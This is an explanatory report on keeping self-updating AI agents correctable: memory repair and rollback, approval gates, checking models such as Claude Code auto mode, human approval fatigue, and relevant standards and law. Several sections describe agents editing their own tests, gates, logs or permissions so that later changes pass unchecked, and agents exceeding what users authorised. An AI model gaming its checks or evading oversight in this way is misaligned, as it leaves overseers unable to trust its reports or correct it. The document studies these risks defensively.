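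Rebuilding everything can cost more than it is worth, so the system chooses items to maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{such that } x_i \leq x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system rebuilds item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the item's value, $c_i$ is the effort needed to rebuild it, and $\lambda$ sets how much effort counts against value. With $\lambda = 1$, a lesson with value 2 that takes 3 units of effort isn't worth rebuilding alone. If a skill with value 10 needs that lesson and takes 4 units of effort, rebuilding both gives a net value of 5, so the system rebuilds both.

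Zhao and colleagues deleted, corrected or replaced sources in two benchmarks. Six existing memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws every item the graph connects to the source and the researchers assumed the graph was complete. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items it considered for repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. Trying every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. An agent may therefore lose most of the work it has built on a bad source when someone removes that source.

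#### When the links are missing or too broad

A complete graph is hard to maintain. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that when a system condenses its memories into a summary, it may destroy the links that a later deletion would follow. One cautious solution is to assume that anything the agent writes depends on everything it read to write it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track files this way. If $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the recorded ancestry of file $z$, and the agent read $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ before writing $z'$, then

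$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

This rule makes missing links less likely, but it can create many false ones. If the shop's agent reads 50 notes before writing each lesson, deleting one note could force the shop to withdraw lessons that weren't based on that note.

*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit such losses by counting an item's sources. It removes items that depend only on the deleted memory and keeps those with other valid sources. But an item with other valid sources can still contain the deleted claim. The method would keep lesson 3 because of note 15, so the shop would still have to rewrite that lesson.

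Restoring the whole memory to an earlier date avoids the search for links, and *MemTxn* (2026) does this without a list of the entries a fault changed. But it also removes every good note written since that date. Restoring everything makes sense if staff notice a false note within an hour, while selective repair is better if they notice it after six months.

Undoing an update also conflicts with erasing personal data, because the first requires old versions that the second must delete. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every old version for auditing and only stops the agent from retrieving outdated ones. That helps a manager who wants to see what the agent's memory contained in May, but not a customer who wants their address erased. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes a message and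 everything the model derived from it. The shop therefore needs one command that withdraws an entry and another that erases its text everywhere, including old versions.

Neither command brings back money. *MemTX* (2026) tries to keep unconfirmed memories from causing irreversible actions. Each new memory starts as tentative, and before the system allows a tool call it can't undo, it checks the status of the memories behind that call. Under such a rule, the shop's agent could remember the claim about banks but couldn't issue a refund based on it until someone had confirmed it.

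### When the agent can edit its own rules, tests or logs

All these repairs depend on records that the agent hasn't altered. Gong and colleagues distinguish changes to something the agent uses in its tasks from "updater revision", which changes the process that produces or approves later updates. A bad refund skill affects refunds, but if the agent removes the test for refunds to strangers from its gate, every later skill can pass without that check. The agents in *Hyperagents* already have some of this power because they can edit their own procedure for making changes.

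An altered test can also hide the damage. If the shop's agent scores 95% in June and 97% in July, the agent may have improved, or the test may have become easier. Gong and colleagues recommend running both versions of the test on the same saved agent. If the June agent scores 95% on the June test and 98% on the July test, the July test is easier.

They also propose a way to measure whether the approval process favours dangerous updates:

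$$\Delta_{\mathrm{sel}} = \sum_k p(k)\,r_k - \sum_k q(k)\,r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the measured risk of candidate update $k$, $q(k)$ is its share of the proposals, and $p(k)$ is its share after selection. Suppose the agent proposes two skills equally often, one that pays strangers in 10% of tests and one that does so in 30%. The average risk is 20%. If the gate always picks the riskier skill, $\Delta_{\mathrm{sel}}$ is 10 percentage points. The shop can calculate this only if it logs rejected proposals as well as accepted ones.

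Designs differ in how firmly they keep the rules out of the agent's hands:

| Design | What protects the rules | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Written instructions to the model that proposes changes | The model may not follow them |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A second model that checks actions before they run | The second model can misjudge an action |
| HarnessFlow | A sandbox that the harness can't rewrite | It limits network access but doesn't judge what a harness does inside the sandbox |
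| The approval system from Hossain and colleagues | A recorder and a gate outside the agent's control | The recorder can miss effects that it doesn't observe |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the second design. The checking model's default rules block attempts to disable logs or edit the agent's own permissions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. In tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Those 52 cases cover many kinds of action, so there is no separate error rate for changes to logs or permissions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

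For logs and permissions, a technical limit is better than a judgement. The shop can send each log entry to a separate account where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. It can keep the gate's tests in another account that staff can update but the agent can't.

Gong and colleagues want any change to tests or update procedures to need final approval from an authority that the change can't replace. They add that a second model used as the verifier isn't necessarily independent, because two models can share blind spots. That is a good reason to have a person approve such changes, provided the person examines them.

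### How people respond to approval requests

People rarely refuse permission requests. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them.

Most requests are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

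Auto mode's checking model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943 and left 110 unblocked.

#### Experience and awareness of risk

Experienced users give agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, based on Anthropic's data, that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, this rises above 40%, while interruptions increase from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That can work for code that a developer can restore, but an interruption comes too late for a refund that has already left the shop's account.

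Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions carefully before approving them. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use might have explained it, since frequent users hear of more problems and see more requests.

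Some approval requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear.

#### Better requests and standing rules

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

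| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain, because the adjusted difference from the full log could range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Linking didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with or without the links. A skill based on a lesson that was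 drawn from a false note is a similar chain, so a manager could easily approve it.

Asking people to write rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some wrote standing rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". These rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's unauthorised activity than people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went through.

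An agent that learns from these approvals could make matters worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. If the shop's agent stopped asking about €60 refunds because a busy manager had approved the last ten, it would be treating the manager's fatigue as permission.

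#### What developers have replaced prompts with

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced an extension to most Claude apps. In auto mode, a checking model lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

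Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

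These studies mostly concern single actions, not lasting changes to an agent's tools or memory. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests people may pay more attention to a few larger decisions, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. The shop could test this by giving its manager one weekly list of changes that shows what the agent can now do that it couldn't before, and occasionally adding a bad change to see whether the manager catches it.

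### What standards and law require

OWASP's December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agents, which is non-binding guidance, includes poisoned memory and compromised components from outside suppliers.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies have to apply. The controls include reviewing and documenting configuration changes, keeping earlier versions for rollback and protecting logs from unauthorised editing. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide which changes need formal control, so an agency could apply the rules to every new tool but not to the notes its agent writes to itself.

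The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logs and a way for people to override or stop the system. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the Act sets no minimum for how many dangerous actions a reviewer must catch, so a company could have a trained reviewer and a working stop button and still miss most of those actions.

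Under the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

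The Act makes an exception for planned changes but doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe future learning to qualify. A company could state in advance that its recruitment agent will save lessons from past hires in memory, but it can't know what those lessons will be. If the agent later learns to prefer applicants from one university, a rejected applicant could argue that this is a substantial modification, even if the company calls it planned learning.
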